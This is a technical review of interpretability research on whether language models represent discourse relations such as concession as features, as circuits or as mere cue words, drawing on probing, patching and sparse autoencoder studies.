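The 80% and 25% are made up, and the benchmark includes many other corpora. Still, the result is within the range of the probes' averages, so an average in the fifties doesn't show that a probe can recognise implicit relations at all.

The results for individual relations don't settle the matter either. Adversative and enablement, the label for purposes and goals, had the highest accuracy of the narrower classes, with peaks around layers 10 to 20. Explanation and evaluation stayed low in every layer. The adversative result could support the relation view, but a probe that relied on wording would probably do best on the same two classes, because most concessions include a connective and English purpose clauses usually start with "to" or "in order to".

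The adversative label covers both contrast and concession, along with PDTB's exceptions and substitutions, so even perfect accuracy on it wouldn't show whether the model distinguishes contrast from concession. The probe also labelled most examples of comparison, the class for similarities, as adversative. Eichin and colleagues attribute this to corpora that don't separate similarities from differences. If they're right, the error comes mostly from the labels, and the adversative score is also a poor measure of whether the model represents incompatibility.

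An older study, *How Does Pretraining Improve Discourse-Aware Translation?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), separated explicit from implicit relations. It trained probes on BERT, GPT-2 and BART, a model with separate reading and writing halves, to find which layers would help a translation system. The probes chose among 19 labels for sentences from the second version of the Penn corpus, and overall accuracy stayed below 60% in every layer of every model. In all three models, accuracy was much lower on implicit relations than on explicit ones, and it was about equally low on relations that writers signal with an expression other than a standard connective. If the probes were detecting the relation itself, one might expect such an expression to help more than it did.

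Huang and colleagues also compared probes on different parts of sentences with explicit connectives in BART. Until layer 11 of 12, a probe on the connective's activations alone did better than a probe on the whole sentence. A probe on the two clauses without the connective improved through the decoder and overtook the connective probe at layer 11. This could mean that BART gradually computes the relation and stores it in the activations of the clauses it connects. However, BART processed the full sentence, including the connective, to produce these activations, so the clauses' activations might contain little more than information about which connective was used.

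GPT-2's results were best in the first layer and got steadily worse in later layers, which fits well with the view that models encode cue words. The word "but" should be easiest to detect near the input, whereas a relation between clauses should take several layers to compute.

Low accuracy on implicit relations doesn't prove that models fail to represent them. These relations are harder for people too, and the information might be present in a form that the probe can't extract. But Godunova and Voloshina (2024), in *Probing of pretrained multilingual models on the knowledge of discourse*, tested models in ten languages and concluded from their poor overall performance that they "do not acquire discourse well enough". Results were similar for languages with much and little training data.

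A better version of the 13-language experiment now looks feasible. The 2025 edition of DISRPT covers 16 languages, and its labels separate contrast from concession. *DiscoExplorer* (2026), which makes the collection searchable online, notes that the format can also record whether a relation is explicit or implicit. Researchers could train a probe on explicit concessions in one language and test it on implicit concessions in another. If the probe succeeded, it would be much harder to attribute the result to a class of connectives, although researchers would still need to check for opposites and other cue words.

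### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can learn a computation that the language model never performs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first layer of the probe by Eichin and colleagues has about 1.6 million trainable weights (3,072 inputs times 512 outputs). If one attention head responded to negation and another to pairs of opposites, the probe could learn that the two together usually indicate an adversative relation, even if nothing in Llama combined them.

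Control probes can test for this. Researchers can train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model or on word identities alone, much as the early studies did. They can also shuffle the labels to see how much a probe of that size memorises. Eichin and colleagues report no such controls. Their comparison of models partly makes up for this, since the same method gave 38.1% for BLOOM-560m and 58.2% for Aya-23-35B. But larger models generally have more heads, which give the probe more inputs. Llama-3.1-70B supplies 15,360, five times as many as the 8B model. The number of heads can't explain everything, because Aya-23-35B did better than models twice its size.

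Eichin and colleagues checked which attention weights mattered. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained mainly on English, the probe reached 46.9% accuracy using only the weights between the two spans, 41.3% using only the weights within them, and 51.9% using all of them. The probe can therefore get most of its accuracy without measuring any direct link between the spans. This weakens the case that it reads a relation between them, but doesn't rule it out. The model processes the whole document, so information from the first span may already have affected the weights inside the second by the time the model computes them.

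The best support for the relation view in this group of studies comes from an experiment where the connective alone can't determine the answer. In *For What Reason?* (2026), Bhattacharyya and Wein had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences joined by "so" or "yet". They call the relation marked by "yet" antithesis, although it fits PDTB's definition of concession. When the first clause is favourable, such as one about studying hard, the correct answer is "able" after "so" and "unable" after "yet". An unfavourable first clause, such as "She breaks rules", reverses these answers, and adding "not" to the first clause generally reverses them again. With no examples in the prompt, Llama reached an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80.

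Bhattacharyya and Wein then trained a small probe on each of Llama's attention heads. At the connective, probes on heads in layers 8 to 16 were generally the best at predicting whether the answer would be "able" or "unable". Probes on heads around layer 10 could also detect whether the first clause was favourable overall, after taking any "not" into account. Probes on a few heads in layer 3 predicted the answer almost perfectly. But when the first clause is favourable, "so" always goes with "able", and a head that carried only the connective would be enough for perfect prediction on those sentences, which makes the layer 3 result less informative.

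Activation patching gives some evidence that the model uses this information. When Bhattacharyya and Wein replaced Llama's activation at "so" with the one from the matching "yet" sentence, or the reverse, they could flip the answer by patching early and middle layers but not later ones. At the last token of the prompt, patching a layer's full output had little effect in the lower layers but flipped the answer from around layer 15. This suggests that Llama combines the connective with the first clause and passes the result to the last token, where it has to answer.

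This clearly takes more than detecting a word, but the operation might be fairly simple. Llama could get nearly every sentence right by classifying the first clause as good or bad news, keeping that label after "so" and reversing it after "yet". This rule is a crude form of denying an expectation. It would not help with "It rained; the streets are dry", where neither clause is obviously good or bad news and, unlike in the experiment's sentences, no connective triggers the reversal.

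## The case that the relation is spread over many components

To continue "Bob is hungry, but" sensibly, a model has to recognise the connective, work out what hunger normally leads to, and make that outcome less likely. Different parts of the model could do these jobs, so there might be no concession feature to find even if the model handled concessions well. A search for features would find one for "but" and perhaps one for hunger, and would miss how they interact.

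The design of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, makes it plausible that the relation is spread over many components. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. Every head and MLP takes the sum of earlier components' outputs as input and adds its own output to that sum, so any component can directly affect any later one. GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, has on the order of 100,000 such connections.

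A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of a behaviour. Miao and Kan searched GPT-2 medium for circuits for 13 PDTB relations, and their results are the main direct evidence for this view.

### The completion task

Miao and Kan have the model choose an ending for "Bob is hungry, so" or "Bob is hungry, but". The prompt lists both endings before the first clause. Only the connective changes, so it determines which ending is right.

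The real examples start from annotated text. In one, an executive has resigned. The original ending, which fits "however", is that he will stay on as a director and consultant. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote an alternative ending to follow "so", in which the company faces leadership problems. For each relation, Miao and Kan chose five other connectives to swap in. The full dataset has 27,754 original-alternative pairs: 11,843 from PDTB, 5,253 from GDTB, a newer corpus with PDTB-style labels, 6,805 from an RST corpus and 3,853 from an SDRT corpus. To find and test circuits, they sampled up to 50 originals per relation from each corpus. One of the two researchers checked 40 pairs by hand and found them all valid.

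GPT-2 medium couldn't do the task at first. After training on the format alone, it chose correctly for 46% of the original connectives and 58% of the swapped ones, where guessing would give 50%. Miao and Kan then trained it on half of the PDTB pairs, and it reached 80% on both. The circuits therefore come from a model that had just learned this task, and ordinary GPT-2 may not contain them.

### Estimating the effect of each connection

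Measuring the patching score $g(e)$ directly, by copying one connection's value from the "so" run into the "but" run, would take a separate run for each of the 100,000 or so connections. Miao and Kan instead used edge attribution patching, which estimates all the scores at once. For a connection $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$,

$$g(e) \approx (\mathbf{z}_u^{\mathrm{so}} - \mathbf{z}_u^{\mathrm{but}})^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(x_{\mathrm{but}})$$

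where $\mathbf{z}_u^{\mathrm{so}}$ and $\mathbf{z}_u^{\mathrm{but}}$ are the outputs of $u$ in the two runs. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ gives the rate at which the model's score $L$ would change if the numbers entering $v$ changed slightly. Multiplying the two assumes that this rate stays the same all the way from the "but" value to the "so" value. In return, two forward runs and one backward pass are enough for every connection, which made the search about 1,000 times faster.

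The assumption is often wrong. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced the method, compared the estimates with true patching effects and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). The estimates were also about twice as large as the real effects. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) proposed an improvement that averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two inputs:

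$$g(e) \approx (\mathbf{z}_u^{\mathrm{so}} - \mathbf{z}_u^{\mathrm{but}})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x_{\mathrm{but}} + \tfrac{k}{m}\,(x_{\mathrm{so}} - x_{\mathrm{but}})\right)$$

On a test of subject-verb agreement, the plain method produced a much worse circuit than the improved one, probably because it missed a crucial connection from the model's input to its first MLP.

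Miao and Kan used the plain method. For each relation, they averaged the estimates over 32 pairs, ranked the connections by absolute size and kept the top 1,000. They then patched the top connections together and measured how much of the full model's preference came back. Let $\Delta L$ be the model's score for the original ending minus its score for the alternative. The measure, called faithfulness, is

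$$F = \frac{\Delta L_{\mathrm{patch}}}{\Delta L_{\mathrm{full}}}$$

Here $\Delta L_{\mathrm{full}}$ comes from the full model with the original connective, and $\Delta L_{\mathrm{patch}}$ from a run with the swapped connective after patching. With no patches, $F$ is well below zero, because the model gives the other ending a higher probability. At 100%, the patched model favors the original ending as strongly as the full model does. Because this step uses actual patches, errors in the estimates could make the method miss important connections but couldn't by themselves produce a high faithfulness score.

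### What 200 connections restore

On average over the 13 relations, patching about 200 connections, or 0.2% of the total, restored about 90% of the full model's effect. Random sets of that size restored almost nothing. Miao and Kan also tried a circuit from an unrelated task called indirect object identification, in which a model reads that John and Mary are in a bar and should complete "Mary gave a beer to" with "John". That circuit levelled off at around 50%. GPT-2 large gave similar results with fewer connections.

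The results differ between relations more than the averages suggest. For conjunction and equivalence, the relations that go with "and" and "in other words", the John-and-Mary circuit did about as well as the discourse circuits or better. It fell much further behind on contrast, concession and the two causal relations, which therefore provide most of the evidence that discourse requires its own connections.

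Miao and Kan stress how few connections are needed, but a handful isn't enough, which matters more for the dispute over features. When they patched only the first few connections, the model moved further towards the wrong ending, and they had to patch around 100 to reverse this. If one connection carried the whole relation, patching it should have immediately moved the model most of the way towards the right ending.

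However, many connections can carry a single feature. Suppose 50 heads each add a little to the same direction, and later components read the total. The model would have a concession feature in the ordinary sense, and the circuit would show how it computes and uses that feature. Patching replaces everything a connection carries, so it can't distinguish this case from one where each connection carries something different. Miao and Kan chose not to use autoencoders because they wanted a picture of the whole model. A next experiment could patch the same 200 connections along only one shared direction. If this restored most of the effect, it would mean that the model uses many components to compute the relation but represents it along a single direction.

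### Other frameworks and linguistic features

The circuits from PDTB also worked on the other corpora. With about 200 connections, they nearly matched the circuits Miao and Kan found using each corpus's own examples. The PDTB circuits did worst on the SDRT data, which consists of chats between players of the board game Catan, with exchanges such as "yay!!!!!" followed by "I don't care who wins now". There they reached only about 50% faithfulness with 100 connections. The first 30 PDTB connections failed on some examples where the first 30 SDRT connections succeeded. In those cases, the PDTB set lacked the connection from the input to the first MLP, which Miao and Kan associate with handling connectives. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that the plain method can miss this connection, so part of the gap may come from how the connections were ranked.

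This transfer does not rule out a circuit that only processes connectives, because the prompts for all four corpora use the same connectives even though the corpora's labels differ. Miao and Kan mapped each RST or SDRT relation to a PDTB relation and used that relation's connective. They even mapped RST's evidence relation to PDTB's reason, which goes with "because".

They also looked for circuits for five linguistic features, here meaning properties of the text. Modality (words such as "could" and "should") overlapped most with the discourse circuits, and coreference (for example, "she" referring back to "Lisa") overlapped least. Antonymy (the use of opposites) overlapped less than synonymy overall, and its overlap was especially weak in causal and temporal relations. Negation overlapped heavily with most relations.

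The discourse and negation circuits may overlap because GPT-2 builds contrast partly out of negation, or simply because both circuits have to process words like "but". One of the negation prompts was "He expected an easy task, but it was", with "not" as the answer, and another contained "though". A coreference prompt also contained a connective, "because".

Some connections appeared in the discourse circuits but in none of the circuits for the five other features. They started in layers 8 to 16 and ended in layers 10 to 20. Miao and Kan conclude that lower layers capture linguistic features and that more abstract discourse processing emerges in higher layers. This is a reasonable guess, but five features are a small sample, and these connections could serve an untested feature. They could also be shared by several discourse relations.

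### Connectives, endings and the format of the task

The two runs are identical up to the connective, so patching any value computed before it changes nothing. If GPT-2 computes the likely result of Bob's hunger before it reaches "but", that step can't appear in the circuit, even if it is essential. The circuit contains the route by which the connective changes the answer. This route may include components that combine the connective with Bob's hunger, but the method would also find a route that didn't use the hunger at all.

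Such a route could work if the endings themselves revealed the answer. Miao and Kan told GPT-4o-mini to make the relation as salient as possible and to use "negation or contrastive signal" in endings for comparisons. GPT-2 could then learn to choose the more negative ending after "however" without relating that ending to the first clause. Miao and Kan also wrote 65 alternative endings by hand and got similar results. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on GPT-4o-mini's style, but people also often use negative words when they write an ending to follow "however".

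Conjunction allows another shortcut. "And" is never one of the swapped-in connectives, so after "and" the right ending always comes from the original corpus and the wrong one from GPT-4o-mini. A model that could tell a journalist's prose from GPT-4o-mini's would get all these cases right. The model's accuracy on conjunction is over 90%. Miao and Kan attribute this to conjunction being the default way to continue a text, which may well be part of the explanation.

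The design also never requires the model to tell concession from contrast. Concession, marked with "however", and contrast, marked with "by comparison", have the same five alternatives: "because", "so", "for example", "specifically" and "in other words". When Miao and Kan merged the two circuits, apparently by keeping the connections they share, 568 of the top 1,000 connections remained. Merging the circuits for the two causal relations, reason and result, left 564, so the concession and contrast circuits are about as similar as those two.

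Any two of the 13 circuits share between 80 and 120 of their top 200 connections. Two random sets would share less than one on average, and the John-and-Mary circuit shares about 20. The overlap could come from common machinery for discourse in GPT-2, or from the prompt format, which is the same for all 13 circuits and which the model had just learned. Some of the shared connections may only help the model choose between two listed endings. A better control would keep the format and the connective and change another part of the prompt. For example, the model could choose between the canteen and bed after "Bob is hungry, so" and "Bob is tired, so". If the resulting circuit also shared 100 connections with the concession circuit, most of the overlap would have little to do with discourse.

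Other work gives reason to expect this. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. With the averaged-gradient method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of the shared components were MLPs. However, their circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs, and individual connections may be more specific to a task.

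The overlap between two circuits does not reliably show whether they function alike. Within PDTB, Miao and Kan found no correlation between how much two circuits overlap and how well one works on the other's relation ($r = -0.007$), and they suggest that the range of overlaps was too narrow to show an effect. When they applied PDTB circuits to GDTB, the correlation was positive ($r = 0.44$). *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports a more extreme case, in which an automatically discovered circuit contained at least 90% of the components in a hand-built John-and-Mary circuit but had a faithfulness of 0%. A circuit can evidently fail because it lacks a few connections, even if it shares many others.

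Miao and Kan ran one small test without connectives, on pairs such as "Girls like math" and "Boys like sports". Disrupting the comparison circuit changed the output fastest, and disrupting the conjunction circuit had little effect. This is some evidence that the comparison circuit does more than process "however". But the circuit could also contain connections that matter for predicting almost any sentence.

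### One circuit among many

A faithfulness of 90% also doesn't show that a relation has one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, even though the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. The standard method had combined two mechanisms, and this couldn't be detected from the scores. They also compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. The concession circuit averages over swaps with five different connectives, and GPT-2 may well handle "however" versus "because" differently from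 "however" versus "for example".

Conversely, one task can have several circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that solve the John-and-Mary task on their own and penalised any overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of these circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each solved the task perfectly. They argue that computation in language models is generally spread over many partly redundant mechanisms.

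Chen and colleagues maintain that the redundancy is part of the model's normal operation. If they are right, their finding supports the distributed view, but it also means that Miao and Kan's 200 connections are only one of many possible sets for concession. However, a search that can switch more than 32,000 connections on or off has so much freedom that it may assemble a working circuit the intact model never uses.

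### Larger models

Bhattacharyya and Wein provide the closest follow-up, with their "so" and "yet" sentences in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They ranked connections with the averaged-gradient method and kept the top 1,000. Prompts with and without worked examples shared 51% of these connections, and only 33.9% when the first clause had an unfavourable verb, such as "breaks" in "She breaks rules". Prompts with favourable and unfavourable verbs shared 60.8% when neither had examples and 79.4% when both had two. Adding examples thus changed more of the circuit than changing the verb did, even though only changing the verb reverses the right answer, and adding examples leaves the sentence and the relation the same. This is some evidence against identifying concession with a particular list of connections, although the test set had only 30 sentences.

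They also measured which answer each layer favoured in Llama. The attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable" whatever the right answer was, and those of layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly pushed towards "able". The final choice depends on the balance of many contributions, as the distributed view predicts. But in the earlier patching experiment, replacing one layer's output at the last token flipped the answer from around layer 15 onwards, which suggests that Llama then gathers the outcome in one place. That outcome could be only the choice between "able" and "unable", with no lasting record of the relation.

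QwQ-32B is a larger model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) labels the links between steps in such reasoning, including whether one step supports or attacks another. It also measures how much a step depends on an earlier one, by hiding the earlier step from the model and recording how much the probabilities of the later step's words change. On competition mathematics, these scores predicted the labelled links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the nearest ones. This counts against a simple match between discourse structure and influence inside the model. But hiding a step removes everything it contributes, including its topic and vocabulary, so the measure may be too crude to detect discourse relations.

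### Features for whole passages

A relation can also be spread over tokens. An ordinary autoencoder describes one token at a time, so it may have no feature for a meaning that only becomes clear over several sentences. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained autoencoders on whole chunks of text, from 32 to 512 tokens long. They used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a much newer model than GPT-2. For a chunk $A$ with $L_A$ tokens, they averaged the activations $\mathbf{h}_t$:

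$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_A = \frac{1}{L_A}\sum_{t=1}^{L_A}\mathbf{h}_t$$

One version, Mean-Chunk, rewrites this average as a sum of a few features, as an ordinary autoencoder does with a single activation. Cross-Chunk uses the features of one chunk to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk, which the model has processed separately. This favours information that the two chunks share, such as their subject. Joint-Chunk does both.

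In random samples of 1,000 features, another language model judged that 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features and 17.2% of an ordinary autoencoder's had a consistent meaning beyond surface wording. Wang and colleagues then chose a feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including causal explanation and backtracking (revising a plan after an obstacle or new information). They tested these features on new passages, rewrites that kept the reasoning but removed cue words such as "wait", and rewrites that kept the cue words but removed the reasoning. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while the features from two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%.

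The gap is this large partly because the rewrites without cues left out the words that had activated the token-level features, while the rewrites without reasoning kept them. The combined scores for all five kinds of reasoning are also less striking. They average the share of cue-free passages on which a feature is active and the share of cue-only passages on which it is inactive, so a feature that was never active would score 50%. Three Joint-Chunk versions scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, and the two token-level autoencoders scored 46.6% and 25.9%.

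Still, the backtracking result shows that a meaning can be hard to find at any single token but correspond to one direction in the average over a passage. The same could be true of concession, since both involve something turning out differently from what the earlier text suggested. Wang and colleagues did not test contrast or concession, and their shortest chunks are several times longer than the sentence about Bob. An average over 32 tokens would include the text around his missed lunch as well. A chunk-level feature is therefore more likely to detect a concession that runs over several sentences, such as an argument that grants an objection at length before answering it.

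## What happens when the connective is inserted, reused or removed

Suppose a feature is active in nearly every sentence that contains "however". It could be responding to the word or to the relation, because "however" nearly always comes with a concession or contrast. The observation has a probability close to 1 under both hypotheses, so it doesn't favour either, and more sentences of the same kind would add nothing. To distinguish the hypotheses, researchers have to find or write sentences that use the connective without a contrast or concession, and others that have the relation but no connective.

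### Four cases

The word and the relation can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of sentence. The table shows invented activation values for three hypothetical features on one example of each kind. Each value is the feature's highest activation at any token in the sentence, because a model that processes text from left to right can't detect the concession in "It rained, but the streets are dry" until it reaches "dry".

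| Sentence | "But" | Concession | Feature for "but" | Feature for "but" between clauses | Feature for concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained, but the streets are dry. | yes | yes | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| We had nothing but rain. | yes | no | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| It rained; the streets are dry. | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| It rained; the streets are wet. | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Nothing but rain" can identify a feature that responds to every "but", though it can't distinguish a concession feature from one that detects "but" only where it joins clauses. The latter is still a word detector, and Pitler and Nenkova's results make it the most defensible version of the word view. Of these four sentences, only "It rained; the streets are dry" separates the two. "It not only rained but also snowed" would also help, since "but" has its joining role there and no expectation is denied.

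It is tempting to reduce the four numbers to an average effect of the word, $W$, and an average effect of the relation, $R$. If $a_{11}$ is the activation with both, $a_{10}$ with the word alone, $a_{01}$ with the relation alone and $a_{00}$ with neither, then

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{11}-a_{01}) + (a_{10}-a_{00})\big] \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{11}-a_{10}) + (a_{01}-a_{00})\big]$$

The feature for "but" has $W = 8$ and $R = 0$, and the concession feature has $W = 0.5$ and $R = 6.5$. The feature for "but" between clauses has $W = R = 4$, so it looks half sensitive to concession even though it is never active without the word. A mixed feature with activations of 9, 4, 3 and 0 has nearly the same averages, 5 and 4, but it does respond to concession alone. Studies should therefore report all four activations.

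The last two sentences in the table differ only in their final word, so a feature for "dry" would look like a concession feature. Changing the first clause as well fixes this. "The sun shone all week; the streets are dry" contains no concession, but replacing "dry" with "wet" creates one. Across the four combinations of weather and streets, no single word predicts the concession, so a feature that tracks it has to combine information from both clauses.

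### Changing the connective without changing the relation

Deleting the connective from a labelled sentence often changes the relation, so it is not a reliable way to get examples of relations without connectives from corpora such as the Penn Discourse Treebank. Liu, Wan and Strube (2024), in *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?*, deleted the connectives from 100 explicit examples and had two trained students label the results. The label changed in 37 cases. Some examples now expressed a different relation, some had become ambiguous, and in others the students could find no relation.

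In one example, the speakers had backed a bill to help somebody "and" were now left dangling in the wind. The original annotators labelled this a conjunction. Without "and", readers tend to see a contrast between what the speakers hoped for and what they got. A researcher who deleted "and" but kept the old label would wrongly count the sentence as having no contrast. Some of the 37 changes are probably ordinary disagreement, because the students' agreement with each other was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

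Liu and colleagues found the same effect with a classifier trained on examples without their connectives. Putting the connective back changed its prediction for about 30% of explicit examples, while adding the connective that annotators had suggested changed it for only about 5% of implicit ones. The best predictor of how much a deletion mattered was whether the connective was a conjunction, like "but", or an adverb, like "however". Deleting a conjunction breaks the sentence's grammar, so "however" is probably the safer word to remove. Whichever word is removed, people need to relabel the sentences after the edit, or the test should start from relations that were already implicit.

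Inserting a connective can create the relation it normally marks. Readers who meet "It rained, but the streets are wet" will look for a reason to have expected dry streets. Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*, tested whether language models learn from connectives in this way, using invented words so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. A reader can infer from "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" that wugs are leafy vegetables. Replacing "although" with "because" reverses the inference.

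The 17 models that Brubaker and colleagues tested generally scored above chance on causal and temporal connectives but consistently at chance on concessive ones. Inserting "because" may therefore lead a model to infer a cause more reliably than inserting "although" leads it to infer a concession. But the task requires several steps of inference, and a model could represent that something is being denied and still fail to infer what a wug is.

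Sentences like "nothing but rain" avoid the problem, because nobody will read a concession into them. But the result of reusing a word this way depends on the autoencoder. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes one autoencoder with a single feature for "too" in both "it was too hot" and "me too", and another with a separate feature for each. The first also merged three uses of "let", including its use to move a discussion to the next point, and the second separated them. If a feature responds the same way to every "but", the autoencoder may be the cause, and the model's activations may still distinguish the uses.

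### Why a sparse code might keep the cue

The most extensive insertion and paraphrase tests so far concern reasoning. Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers have looked for "reasoning features" by picking features that are much more active on this text than on ordinary text. Written-out reasoning is full of "Wait", "But" and "Let", so this procedure would also pick a feature that detected only one of those words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that autoencoders may even favour such features and give a mathematical model of why.

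In their model, an activation on reasoning text has two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ stands for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the choice of steps. It is random and spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all at right angles to $\mathbf{v}_1$ and to each other. Its expected squared length is always 1, so the share along each direction shrinks as $k$ grows.

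The autoencoder has to describe $\mathbf{h}$ with a list of strengths $\mathbf{z}$, one for each direction. Ma and colleagues assume the best case, in which its dictionary $\mathbf{W}$ already contains all $k$ directions exactly. It then chooses the strengths that minimise

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

which is the usual reconstruction error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of strength. Because the directions are at right angles, each strength can be worked out separately. If $x_i$ is how far $\mathbf{h}$ extends along direction $i$, the best strength is

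$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

Every component thus loses $\lambda/2$, and anything smaller than that disappears. The cue is one large component and loses only a little. The varied part consists of many components with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and as $k$ grows, nearly all of them fall below the cutoff. The theorem puts a limit on what survives:

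$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{z}_{2:k} \rVert_2^2\right] \;\le\; b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_{2:k}$ is the list of strengths without the cue, and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. If $\lambda/b$ is fixed, the limit falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

Suppose $a = b = 1$, so the cue and the varied part start out equally large, and $\lambda = 0.4$, so the cutoff is 0.2. The cue's remaining strength is 0.8. If the varied part is spread over four directions, each component is typically about 0.5, and about half of the varied part's squared length remains. If it is spread over 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1, and only about 1% remains.

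Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the $K$ largest strengths. These recover at most a fraction

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

of the varied part, which comes to about 11% when $K$ is 50 and there are 10,000 directions.

Applied to connectives, the cue would be "but" and the varied part would be the rain, the streets, the canteen and everything else that differs from one concession to the next. The theorem would then explain why an autoencoder has a feature for "but" and none for concession. However, it assumes that the varied part contains nothing stable. If all concessions shared a direction, perhaps one for a denied expectation, an autoencoder could keep it as easily as the one for "but", and the theorem would predict that it survives. The relation view and the distributed view disagree about whether such a direction exists, so the theorem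 can't favour either. It does show that an autoencoder could miss a relation that the model represents in a spread-out form. Ma and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation for their experiments, since it also leaves out how an autoencoder learns its directions.

### Inserting a few words

The main experiments used three open models: Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-4B and a version of Llama-8B that DeepSeek trained on reasoning. They covered seven combinations of model and layer, each with two sets of reasoning text, for 14 configurations in total. One set contained worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the other contained answers to general questions. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other documents. Each source supplied 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens.

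For each feature, they recorded the highest activation in every passage and compared reasoning with ordinary text using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread within each group:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\mathrm{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\mathrm{ordinary}}}{s_{\mathrm{pooled}}}$$

They kept the 100 features with the largest $d$ in each configuration. These are the features that earlier studies would have called reasoning features.

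Ma and colleagues then found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages in eight ways. Some methods placed three tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it or replaced random words with them, and others inserted sequences of two or three tokens. For each feature, they compared 500 passages with the insertion to 500 without, and classified the feature by whichever method had the largest effect. The averages in the last column are computed from their results for each configuration.

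| Class | Largest effect of insertion | Range over 14 configurations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \ge 0.8$ | 23–66% | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$ | 6–16% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$ | 14–25% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$, or not statistically significant | 10–55% | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates thus responded at least weakly to a few inserted tokens. The upper end of the range counts even small effects as responses. With $d = 0.2$, two bell curves overlap by about 92%, so an insertion with that effect hardly changes what the feature does. The 44% in the top class are better evidence for the word view.

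Ma and colleagues also report that in one layer of Gemma-3-12B, inserting tokens into ordinary text raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. But a few very active features dominate that average. The median was 26 for ordinary text, 69 with insertions and 144 for reasoning text, so the typical feature still responded much more to reasoning text than to ordinary text with inserted tokens.

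*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reports a full rerun on the DeepSeek model that closely reproduced the basic result, with 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes, compared with 46, 12, 19 and 23 in the original run.

This result is weaker in other models. Only 6% to 8% of the candidates were in the top class in Gemma-2-9B, and 1% to 2% in Gemma-2-2B. In both models, more than 40% were context-dependent. Ma and colleagues tested a single layer in each. Many of the dashboards for "but" and "however" come from these two models, so the Gemma 3 percentages may not apply to those features.

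Insertion can also show only that a word is enough to activate a feature, not that the feature responds to nothing else. The mixed feature with activations of 9, 4, 3 and 0 would probably count as token-driven under this test, although it also responds to concession without "but".

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

The context-dependent features might have been the real reasoning features, so Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 from each configuration more rigorously. They gave another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, the passages and tokens that most activated each feature and used it to generate a hypothesis about what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that fitted the hypothesis, which counted if it raised the feature above half of its highest activation on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of the reasoning passages,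 which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini could revise its hypothesis over up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features in the main experiments met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Nor did any of the 126 others in the appendix, which covers further models and other ways of picking candidates. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", and it was equally active whether the sentence went on to wiping a table or to a calculation.

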